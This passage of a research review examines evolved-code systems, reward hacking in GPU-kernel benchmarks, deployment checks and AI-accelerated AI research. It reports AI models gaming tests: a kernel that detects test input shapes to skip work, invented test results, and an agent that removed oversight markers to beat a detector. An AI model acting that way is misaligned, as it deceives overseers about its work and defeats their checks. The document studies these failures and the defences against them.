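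Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) report a lower rate in *SOL-ExecBench*. They ran an AI agent on 235 problems taken from recent AI models, and their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. The agent also exploited ambiguities in the wording of some draft problems, which the researchers removed from the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on KernelBench with hidden inputs. On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the standard test and failed a hidden one. Not all of these kernels were hacks. One from GPT-5.5, for example, used a variance formula that loses accuracy when the inputs are very large or very small.

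The clearest hack involved ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test. If it did, the kernel returned the input unchanged; otherwise, it computed ReLU properly. The evaluator recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

Chance and selection don't explain this case well. Each model wrote only five kernels per problem, and the prompt contained the code that generated the test data. Zhang and colleagues call the hack deliberate. Whether or not that word suits a model, a model can read the test and write code to fit it, whereas blind mutation could find the flaw only by accident. The simple estimate at the start of this section therefore understates the risk when the prompt reveals how the evaluator works.

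The three rates don't show whether reward hacking has become more or less common, because the studies looked for different things and counted them differently. One study counted final kernels, another counted submissions, and the third counted problems on which any of seven models failed.

Zhang and colleagues' study also had a larger source of inflated results than hacking, which was an unfair baseline. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under the stricter evaluation, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the fall came from letting PyTorch use a faster mode of matrix arithmetic, which programmers can turn on with one line of code. On problems that combine several operations, this change alone cut the speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests had a larger effect, cutting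 the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17.

### Do stronger models do it more?

The evidence is limited. *Kevin* (2025), which describes another model trained to write kernels, reports frequent hacking by a small model with 7 billion parameters. The model often copied the PyTorch program or called it from inside its own. According to *Kevin*, a weak model rarely produces a correct kernel, so the hacks are the only attempts that earn a reward, and training reinforces them.

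The researchers switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters to prevent this, but some hacking continued in a less obvious form. The model wrote its own code for simple steps and left the computationally heavy ones, which were the point of the exercise, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

A stronger model therefore seems able to solve more tasks without cheating, but also to find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss. GPT-5.5 wrote the ReLU hack and also had the best overall results in Zhang and colleagues' tests. One example doesn't establish a trend, though, and none of these studies compares hacking rates across models of different strength on the same tasks.

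### Which defences work

Running kernels in separate processes is a good defence against attacks on the test harness. A kernel can't return the reference answer if that answer is never in memory the kernel can reach. Lin and colleagues run submissions in isolated processes, fix the GPU's clock speed, clear its cache and scan the code for known tricks. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a different type of AI processor, goes further and rejects any run whose timing tools are no longer trustworthy. The details of its detectors are secret.

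Hidden tests help only if they vary whatever the program exploits. New input sizes would have missed the ReLU hack, because the genuine kernel would have handled them. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed and changed the values by tripling them, dividing them by 100 or reversing their signs. Reversing the signs caught the most failures.

Even these tests missed some errors. One kernel written by Kimi K2.6, an open model, matched predictions with the wrong set of labels. The output was an average over about a billion random entries, so the mistake hardly changed it. The kernel appeared to run 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a hack, but it looks just like an ordinary bug, and selection by score would favour it in either case.

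Evolution frameworks normally send test results back to the model, which creates a further difficulty. If the feedback reveals which hidden test a candidate failed, later candidates can adapt to that test without fixing the fault. Some tests therefore have to stay out of the feedback loop until the search ends. Keeping the test data out of the prompt may also help. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the four problems with confirmed hacks, and the hacks did not return. Four problems are too few to show how well it works in general.

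An evaluator written independently by someone else is unlikely to have the same flaw as the original. Outsiders found the AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator exploit in roughly this way. Writing a second evaluator takes more work than adding a test, but only the final program needs to be checked with it.

Physical limits provide another independent signal. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task, from the amount of arithmetic and data involved. The same reasoning exposes the ReLU hack. The test input had about 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, so an honest kernel had to read 6.4 gigabytes and write 6.4 gigabytes. The GPU can move 4.8 terabytes a second, which gives a minimum of

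$$\frac{12.9 \times 10^{9}}{4.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.0027 \text{ seconds}.$$

A kernel that finishes faster than this limit allows has skipped some of the work, unless the limit was miscalculated. The check works even if nobody knows the trick, but it can't catch a hack that stays within the limit.

Reading the code also catches tricks that tests miss. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including kernels that only copy their input, and code that adds zeros and multiplies by ones to appear to do real computation. The system detects them with a program that traces whether the custom code is really used and a language model that acts as a judge. People still need to review difficult cases, but the judges can reduce their workload. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, at least one judge flagged 48 of the 453 kernels, few enough for a person to read in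 a reasonable time.

### Can people close every loophole?

Optimists can reply that each flaw needs fixing only once. The fix is often short, like the rule that every expert must have a copy, and other researchers can reuse it. KernelBench's developers have released a version with larger problems and more varied tests. After Zhang and colleagues applied their own stricter tests, they confirmed only four hacks among 453 fast kernels.

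That figure is probably too low, because it includes only kernels that both judges flagged. Claude alone flagged eight more. These may not count as hacks, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as incorrect simplifications that passed the improved tests because their errors happened to be small enough.

An older experiment described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* shows how a repair can lead to a subtler exploit. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, the organisms evolved to use their faster method only at random, so some passed the test and sped up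 afterwards. Selection alone was enough to get around the repair, without any understanding of the test.

The known cases are also biased towards large false gains, which are easier to notice. Researchers are likely to inspect a speed-up of 374 times, but they could mistake one of 2% for ordinary progress. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, a kernel by Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced a network's random starting values with zeros. This gave a speed-up of about 2% and changed the output too little for the test to detect. A long search could accumulate many such changes.

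Researchers could measure how serious this problem is by planting obvious and subtle flaws in an evaluator and running searches of different strengths against it. If stronger searches mostly found better programs that did the task as intended, there would be a much better case for repairing flaws as they appear. If they found more of the subtle flaws, the absence of known exploits would offer little reassurance.

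Until someone runs that experiment, confidence in a result should depend on whether there is a good check outside the search. A mathematical construction can be checked with a proof, and a GPU kernel can be checked against a physical limit and with a second evaluator. A score based on a language model's opinion is easier to exploit, as the multi-agent task showed, so it needs a separate measure of whether the work was done.

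## Use in live systems: reported gains and checks before release

Daily use tests an evolved program in ways that no evaluator can fully reproduce, because real workloads don't share the evaluator's flaws. Google has published the most about such programs, but in varying detail. For the data-centre scheduler, it has published the code, the tests and the measured gain. For some later results, it has published a single percentage or no figure.

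### Google's own systems

Borg is the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while half its processor capacity is idle. That capacity is then stranded, because no further job fits. The evolved rule helps Borg avoid this. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

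$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, while also weighing other objectives.

The two fractions sum to 2 when $c = m$ and to more otherwise, so the rule penalises machines on which the job would take a much larger share of one free resource than of the other. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free scores −3. A machine with 5 cores and 160 GB free scores about −9, because the job would leave it with one core and 144 GB of memory, most of which would be stranded.

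Novikov and colleagues evolved the rule in a simulator based on past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then released it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements after the release confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers otherwise stranded capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity, which makes room for more jobs but does not speed them up. Google preferred the rule to one from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

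For Gemini, AlphaEvolve optimised a kernel that multiplies large matrices in blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the size, using half of the matrix shapes collected from real users, and the researchers kept the other half for testing. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel accounts for about a twentieth of training time. Google uses the rule in production. The saving in engineers' time is less certain, because the search replaced several months of work according to the paper but only weeks according to Novikov and colleagues' announcement.

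AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software that later processes such designs found the same saving independently, so the benefit was mainly in finding it earlier. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues described a "counterintuitive" circuit in the next generation of TPUs, but gave no figures for its size or power use.

The same announcement gives three newer results:

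- **Spanner**, Google's distributed database, stores new data in sorted files and regularly merges them, a process called compaction. Each merge writes old data again. Write amplification is the amount written to storage divided by the amount users asked to write, and new compaction rules reduced it by 20%. If 1 GB of new data used to cause 10 GB of writing, it now causes 8 GB. Merging less often can achieve this, but reads may then have to check more files, and Google gave no figures for read speed.
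- **Compiler work** reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. This refers to the programs themselves, not to users' data. Google credits AlphaEvolve with "insights" for the new compiler strategies, so engineers may have done much of the design.
- **Cache replacement** rules improved after two days of work with AlphaEvolve, where people had needed months. The announcement doesn't give the improvement in performance or a baseline.

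Google presents all three as improvements to its infrastructure, but it doesn't describe their release or say how long it measured them.

### Simulations and offline tests

Other results in the announcement are not evidence of live use. The best known concerns electricity grids. Operators have to choose how much power each generator supplies so that they meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding limits on voltages and power lines. A trained neural network can produce an answer quickly, but the answer is useful only if it is feasible, meaning it stays within all the limits. AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of feasible answers from 14% to over 88%, so far fewer would need further correction.

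Google says this work shows potential in simulations, and the announcement doesn't name any grid operator that uses it. The 88% figure doesn't measure savings on electricity, because a feasible answer can still be expensive.

AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a kernel used in most large language models, by 32%. It worked on the configuration of a model that Google runs at large scale, but Novikov and colleagues don't report that Google put the faster kernel into service.

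### What customers report

Google at first promoted the commercial service with its own results. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), announcing the private preview in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, cited the scheduler, the Gemini kernel and the TPU circuits. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius added statements about 16 outside organisations for the general release in July 2026. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that every figure comes from Google or a customer and that there are no independent benchmarks.

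| Company | Reported gain | Baseline | Test details in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM Logistic | 10.4% better warehouse routing | An already optimised method | None |
| Klarna | Training throughput doubled | Its existing training pipeline | Three weeks of search, nearly 6,000 candidates |
| Coolblue | Forecast error over 5% lower | The forecast in production | 28-day forecasts, 200 rounds |
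| Kinaxis | Accuracy measures over 22% better, running time over 90% lower | Its mature algorithms | Early testing on benchmark datasets |
| WPP | Predictions 5 to 10% more accurate | Its earlier models | Several use cases |

None of the five statements gives the dates or length of the test period. Sources that repeat the figures can also omit their qualifications. Novikov and colleagues give WPP's gain as 10%, the top of its range, and InfoQ doesn't mention that Kinaxis used benchmark datasets.

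Gains on an artificial benchmark can shrink when the code is tested in the full product. *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (JetBrains, 2026) describes work on a B-tree, a data structure that keeps records sorted. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, uses one in its code editors to index a project so that programmers can search it. Most searches of more than 50 rounds improved the score on an artificial benchmark by 15 to 20%. The engineers then tested five candidates in the full editor on a sample project, and only two brought a statistically significant gain. The best cut indexing time by 4.6%, from 17.4 seconds to 16.6.

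JetBrains makes this distinction clearly, and it planned to check next whether users benefit. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius nevertheless write that the company improved its editor's performance by "over 15-20%". InfoQ attributes the figure to code completion, but JetBrains did not measure code completion.

FM Logistic has the clearest case of live use. Its program groups warehouse orders into batches of 16 to shorten the distance workers travel. According to FM Logistic, the site has over 17,700 picking locations and operates around the clock. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria report that the pilot in Poland now runs in production. The company says the program saves over 15,000 km a year, which implies a previous total of roughly 144,000 km. The annual saving must be a projection, because the company introduced the program in early 2026 and Google was already quoting the figure in May.

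Other customers use the results more cautiously. The chemical company BASF evolved a model of its supply network to support its planners' decisions rather than replace them, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria.

### Meta's GPU code

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a comparable system at Meta, which writes kernels mainly for the models that rank advertisements. The system scores each kernel by dividing the PyTorch version's running time by the kernel's running time, and gives a zero to any kernel that fails the correctness test. Meta also designs its own AI chips, and public language models were not trained on code for them, so the system looks up relevant parts of the chips' manuals and adds them to the prompt.

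Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a company blog post, reports that throughput rose by over 60% for one advertising model on Nvidia GPUs. The baseline already used optimised libraries, which makes the comparison fairer than one with plain PyTorch. With 60% more throughput, 625 GPUs can do the work of 1,000. Training throughput for another model rose by over 25% on Meta's own chips. The post doesn't give the test periods or the effect on response times.

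Adding a slow kernel where none exists can be more useful than speeding up an existing one. If a chip has no kernel for one step of data preparation, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. For one production model, doing so raised the 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

### From a high score to a live system

Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* describes the final step as putting the best program directly into the customer's system, and doesn't mention code review, a live trial or rollback. Google's advice on the search is stricter. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends giving an incorrect program a failing score however fast it is, and reports that many users confirm the winners with a more resource-intensive test. The customer is responsible for the evaluator's security.

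A careful release includes several more checks, because each catches different faults.

**Code review** can catch a program that scores well for the wrong reason. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, a 2026 paper on an AI system that improves a search engine's ranking, calls code audits "non-optional" because some bugs improved the score. It also describes notes on each version that help reviewers follow the changes.

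**Equivalence tests** run the old and new programs on the same inputs and check that the outputs are either identical bit for bit or within a set tolerance. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Requiring identical bits therefore rules out some harmless speed-ups, but a loose tolerance can hide real errors. Meta describes its test as bitwise, while the technical paper refers to numerical accuracy checks. For FlashAttention, Novikov and colleagues compared outputs on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input.

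**Limits on time and memory** contain the damage from an unexpected workload if the system switches back to the old program when the new one exceeds them. The old program therefore has to stay installed and tested.

**A canary release** sends a small share of live traffic to the new program while the old one handles the rest. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending it 5 to 10% of traffic and monitoring for 24 to 48 hours. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) adds automatic rollback, which returns all traffic to the old version if the measurements get worse. Both papers discuss changes to language-model applications, but the procedure is the same for evolved code.

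A canary finds common faults quickly. If a service handles a million requests a day, a canary that receives 5% of them for two days handles 100,000 requests, so a fault that affects one request in 10,000 should appear about ten times. The same canary may miss a fault that only month-end traffic triggers.

Small gains take longer to confirm. Two schedulers can't easily share the same machines, so the operator has to give the new one to whole data centres and compare them with others. Suppose usable capacity varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a gain of 0.7 points to be twice its standard error, each group needs $n$ daily measurements, where

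$$3\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.35,$$

so $n$ is about 147. With 50 data centres in each group this takes three days, but with one in each it takes five months. A small company may never be able to tell whether a gain the size of Google's is real.

**Monitoring** has to cover more than the quantity that the search improved. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that proposes changes for live trials and tracks "guardrail" measures alongside the main one. Opinions about a change can't replace the trial, since a language model's overall score correctly ranked a change that improved the main measure above one that made it worse only about 87% of the time.

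**A named person who approves the release** has a reason to examine it properly. *AURA*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that diagnose faults in recommendation systems, treats engineer review as a safety mechanism because a named owner is responsible if a change breaks production. The agents can read live data but not alter it, and they write code only in an isolated copy of the repository. Engineers can dismiss any suggestion.

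The main public accounts of deployment mention only some of these steps:

| Step | Google's scheduler | JetBrains' index | Meta's GPU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Not described | By engineers | Not described |
| Correctness | The rule only ranks machines that can run the job | Unit tests | Comparison with reference code |
| More realistic test | Recent workloads not used in the search | Full editor on a sample project | Input sizes from production |
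| Monitoring after release | Measurements across all data centres | Planned | Not described |
| Approval | Not described | Engineers decide, no name given | Not described |
| Canary, rollback, live limits on time and memory | Not described | Not described | Not described |

Large companies have standard procedures for releasing software and probably used them here. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) reports that people oversee important decisions in the company's wider system for improving its advertising models, which uses KernelEvolve. A customer who copied only the published steps would leave out most of the protection against a bad release.

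### Documented faults and plausible harm

The announcements by Google, JetBrains and Meta report no outage or other harm to users from an evolved program. This is weak reassurance, because companies that publish their successes have little reason to include failures. The documented faults come from testing and development, and include the crashes and slowdowns that Zhou and colleagues found, bugs that improved scores in the search-ranking project, and suggestions in *AURA* that referred to nonexistent files.

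The same faults could plausibly cause harm in live use. A crash in a load balancer could stop every service that depends on it. A slow scheduler is open to deliberate overload, as Zhou and colleagues warn, but ordinary growth in traffic could have the same effect. Suppose placement requests reach a scheduler at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and the scheduler can handle $\mu$ per second. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time to deal with a request, including the wait, is

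$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

With 50 requests a second and 10 milliseconds of work for each, $\mu$ is 100 and the average time is 20 milliseconds. If an evolved scheduler increases the work to 18 milliseconds per request, the average time rises ninefold to 180 milliseconds, even though the work has less than doubled. At 20 milliseconds of work, the queue grows without limit.

A program can also improve the measured result by making something unmeasured worse. For example, a kernel can increase throughput by waiting to process requests in larger groups, which makes each user wait longer. Coolblue's evaluator strictly penalised forecasts that were too low because the company wanted to avoid running out of stock. This is reasonable, but it could fill the warehouse with unsold goods if nobody also tracked storage costs. No published evidence shows that either problem occurred in these deployments.

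Evolved code can also cause maintenance problems, which take longer to appear. The Borg rule is a single short formula, but Engram's Prism program runs to hundreds of lines. New generations of hardware arrive every 12 to 18 months and can make the optimisations in Meta's kernels useless. Meta then runs the search again, so its engineers maintain the evaluator and the manuals instead of each kernel. This works well for planned changes, but a new search takes hours, so during an outage somebody has to understand the current code or switch it off.

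### Accepting only small changes

Developers can reduce these risks by accepting only changes that a person can review properly. *ReForge* (2026) describes a system for video streaming, where a program repeatedly chooses the picture quality to suit the viewer's connection. Five existing programs stay fixed, and a language model writes only the short rules for choosing between them. When the service encounters a new network, the model revises the rules using a few recorded sessions. The system adopts the revision only if it passes a test in simulation.

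Small changes still need that test. Of the three language models studied, only Claude Opus 4.7 followed the measurements in every version of the task. The other two wrote rules that the measurements did not support, or code that did not compute what it should.

The restriction also slows releases. Suppose engineers split a 450-line rewrite into nine changes of 50 lines, each with a two-day canary. Running the trials one after another takes 18 days, instead of two for the whole rewrite. Testing several changes together is faster, but then nobody can tell which one helped. The search-ranking team had this problem because its company's live trials combine many changes, so *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* does not attribute any live gain to the AI system's work alone.

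Some improvements may be lost altogether. A strict size limit could exclude deep rewrites like those Klarna's engineers credit to AlphaEvolve, which none of them would have tried. Other rewrites, such as Engram's solution to Cloudcast, improve the score only after several steps that make it worse. *ReForge* is also limited, because it can never do better than the most suitable of its five programs at each moment.

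A reasonable compromise is to restrict only the code that goes live, not the search. Engineers can take a long evolved program, remove the parts that contribute little and review what remains. How much code they should accept depends on how well they can test it. A long kernel is acceptable if they can compare its output with a trusted reference on every kind of input it will receive. A scheduler has no single right answer to compare against and affects every job in a data centre, so the case for keeping its rules as short as Borg's is much stronger.

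## When these systems speed up AI development itself

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write candidate programs, and a kernel it evolved has shortened Gemini's training. A better Gemini can then write better candidates. The same loop is possible with chips, GPU code, training methods and agent scaffolds, because each affects the model or agent that runs the next search.

Some improvements speed up AI development sooner than others. A better circuit helps only after the new chips are made and installed, while a faster kernel helps as soon as engineers release it. An agent that improves its own scaffold can use the new version on its next attempt. Novikov and colleagues report that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its TPUs. They also list neural-network components and safety measures for frontier models among its uses, but give no details.

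A faster kernel improves the next search only indirectly. Cutting Gemini's training time by 1% frees up computing time, which makes the model better at writing programs only if Google uses it for more training or experiments.

### What small savings add up to

Suppose a framework finds ten improvements in a row, and each cuts the remaining training time by 1%. The total saving is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096,$$

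or 9.6%. At that rate, it would take 69 improvements to halve the training time. Each part of the code also has a ceiling. A kernel that accounts for a twentieth of training time can never save more than 5%, however fast it becomes.

This calculation leaves out the feedback. A stronger model may find larger improvements, but a search usually finds the easiest ones first. If the first cut is 1% and each later cut is only 80% as large as the one before, ten cuts save 4.4%, and further cuts would never bring the total to 5%. If each cut is instead 20% larger than the last, ten save 23% and progress accelerates. So a feedback loop can exist without leading to rapid growth. Google has published only one figure for the saving in Gemini's training time, which is too little to tell whether its gains are growing or shrinking.

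A better training method can save much more in one step. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, a new rule for updating the model's weights, called Muon, cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. This 21% reduction is about as much as 23 successive cuts of 1%. Muon was invented by people, and for the loop to have a large effect, AI would need to find methods like it as well as faster code for existing ones.

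Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley welcome a virtuous cycle in which AI improves computer systems and better systems speed up AI research. Several of their tasks, including expert load balancing and Prism, already involve the systems that run AI models. However, their searches were already cheap, so cheaper model calls would save them little. A better model would help them more, but training one takes more than faster systems.

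### An agent that rewrote its own code

The best-known experiment with a closed loop, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), improved a scaffold rather than a model. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

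The first agent was deliberately simple, combining a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analysed the logs from its own tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system tested the modified agent on ten tasks, then on more if it did well. Any new agent that could still edit code joined the archive.

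The agents could not change the model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, but they did change how they worked. One began replacing an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and later ones made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

Two benchmarks guided separate runs. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix problems in real software, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages.

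| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
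| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, using OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark suggests that the search partly selected agents that were lucky or that suited the 50 tasks it used. Most of the gain was real, though, since the agent evolved on SWE-bench also did much better on Polyglot and with other models. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less when tested on SWE-bench.

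In the control run most relevant to the feedback loop, the first agent stayed unchanged and wrote all the modifications. Gains in that run levelled off early, so agents that were better at programming seem to have been better at improving agents too, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues had assumed. Newer models have since overtaken the agents' scores. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and part of the gain came from adding features that a human designer would have included from the start.

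### Invented test results and missing markers

A separate experiment in the same study went wrong. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the system the goal of stopping this behaviour.

To detect invented results, the researchers added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could score up to 1 for not imitating tool calls, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model.

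Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached an average of 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results.

The underlying model invented the results, and a change to the scaffold removed the markers. Neither is good evidence of a plan to deceive. The changed code stored the same information in a tidier format, and a comment in it described the change that way. Selection then favoured the agent because of its score. The detector's code was hidden from the agents, and this kind of hacking was more frequent when they could read it. Hiding it did not solve the problem, because the detector relied on markers in code that the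 agents could edit.

### Later self-improving systems

Later projects have made more of the self-improvement process open to change. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Hyperagents* lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them and reports gains in more than one field. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task instead of in a separate search beforehand.

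The same survey covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's value as a parent from all the agents descended from it, because the agent that programs best may not produce the best descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore remain a good choice of parent if its descendants do well.

These systems improve the code around a language model. The result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that this can make an existing model much more useful, but not that an agent can find a better way to train the next model.

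### Can AI do open-ended research?

Inventing a training method usually takes open-ended research, in which an agent has to decide what to try and judge what the results mean. Agents have had trouble with such work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but their research fell short, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors may have preferred their own approach.

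Progress is much faster where answers are easy to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

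The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long people need for the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

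METR also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. This weakness matters particularly for evolution frameworks, because somebody has to write an evaluator before a search can start.

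### Research inside the laboratories

Results from real work are less impressive than benchmark results but are also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for model-serving software.

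These rates imply a time horizon of a few hours at most, compared with METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks have clear goals, while a company's tasks often depend on unwritten knowledge. That difference also makes the company's figures better for estimating how much AI speeds up the company's research.

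METR examined the overall effect at Anthropic in a separate 11-week study. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR estimates that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still direct the work, and METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

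The 1.9-fold estimate is uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that Anthropic also redacted parts of the report, which makes the findings harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive on average. People often misjudge such things, but the figure could be accurate and still fit with the much smaller overall gain. If work that once took 52% of the time became 12 times as fast and nothing else changed, the whole project would run

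$$\frac{1}{0.48 + 0.52/12} \approx 1.9$$

times as fast. The same arithmetic limits the gain from automating the search for algorithms in systems research.

None of these figures isolates the effect of evolution frameworks. Coding assistants, automated experiments and other tools all contribute, and neither company reports how much of the gain comes from evolved programs. The METR study does suggest that AI can speed up its own development considerably while people still direct the most important work.

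### Should anyone slow the loop down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks the use of AI to build more capable AI needs a speed limit. His outline for a law includes risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would also let the government block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

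A wait would slow research by less than its full length, because researchers could go on using the previous model. If research runs $v_1$ times as fast with the old model and $v_2$ times as fast with the new one, a wait of $d$ days costs

$$d\left(1 - \frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

days of progress. With speeds of 1.9 and 2.2, a 14-day wait costs about two days and a 90-day wait costs about 12. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 90-day wait would cost 45 days. The rule would therefore cost little after a small improvement and much more after a large one, when evaluators would most need the time. Under such a rule, Google could keep using an older Gemini to evolve training code but would have to wait before switching to a much stronger one.

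Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. His critics think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the required tests and audits would really constrain companies, which could satisfy the wording of a law without changing what they do. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, rather than delay it.

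In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI may automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly institutions adapt than on how capable the models become, so they recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

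The research results support Kapoor and colleagues on the gap, which appears in both METR's tests and the two case studies with unpublished papers. The evidence on pace is more mixed. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to slow Anthropic's progress over the next year, so a laboratory may be able to speed up well before the rest of society adapts. This would be consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' claim, which concerns AI's wider effects, but it gives governments a reason to monitor research inside the companies. Outside evaluators and Amodei's waiting period address what happens inside the companies, while resilience addresses what happens after release.

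### Containing agents that run their own code

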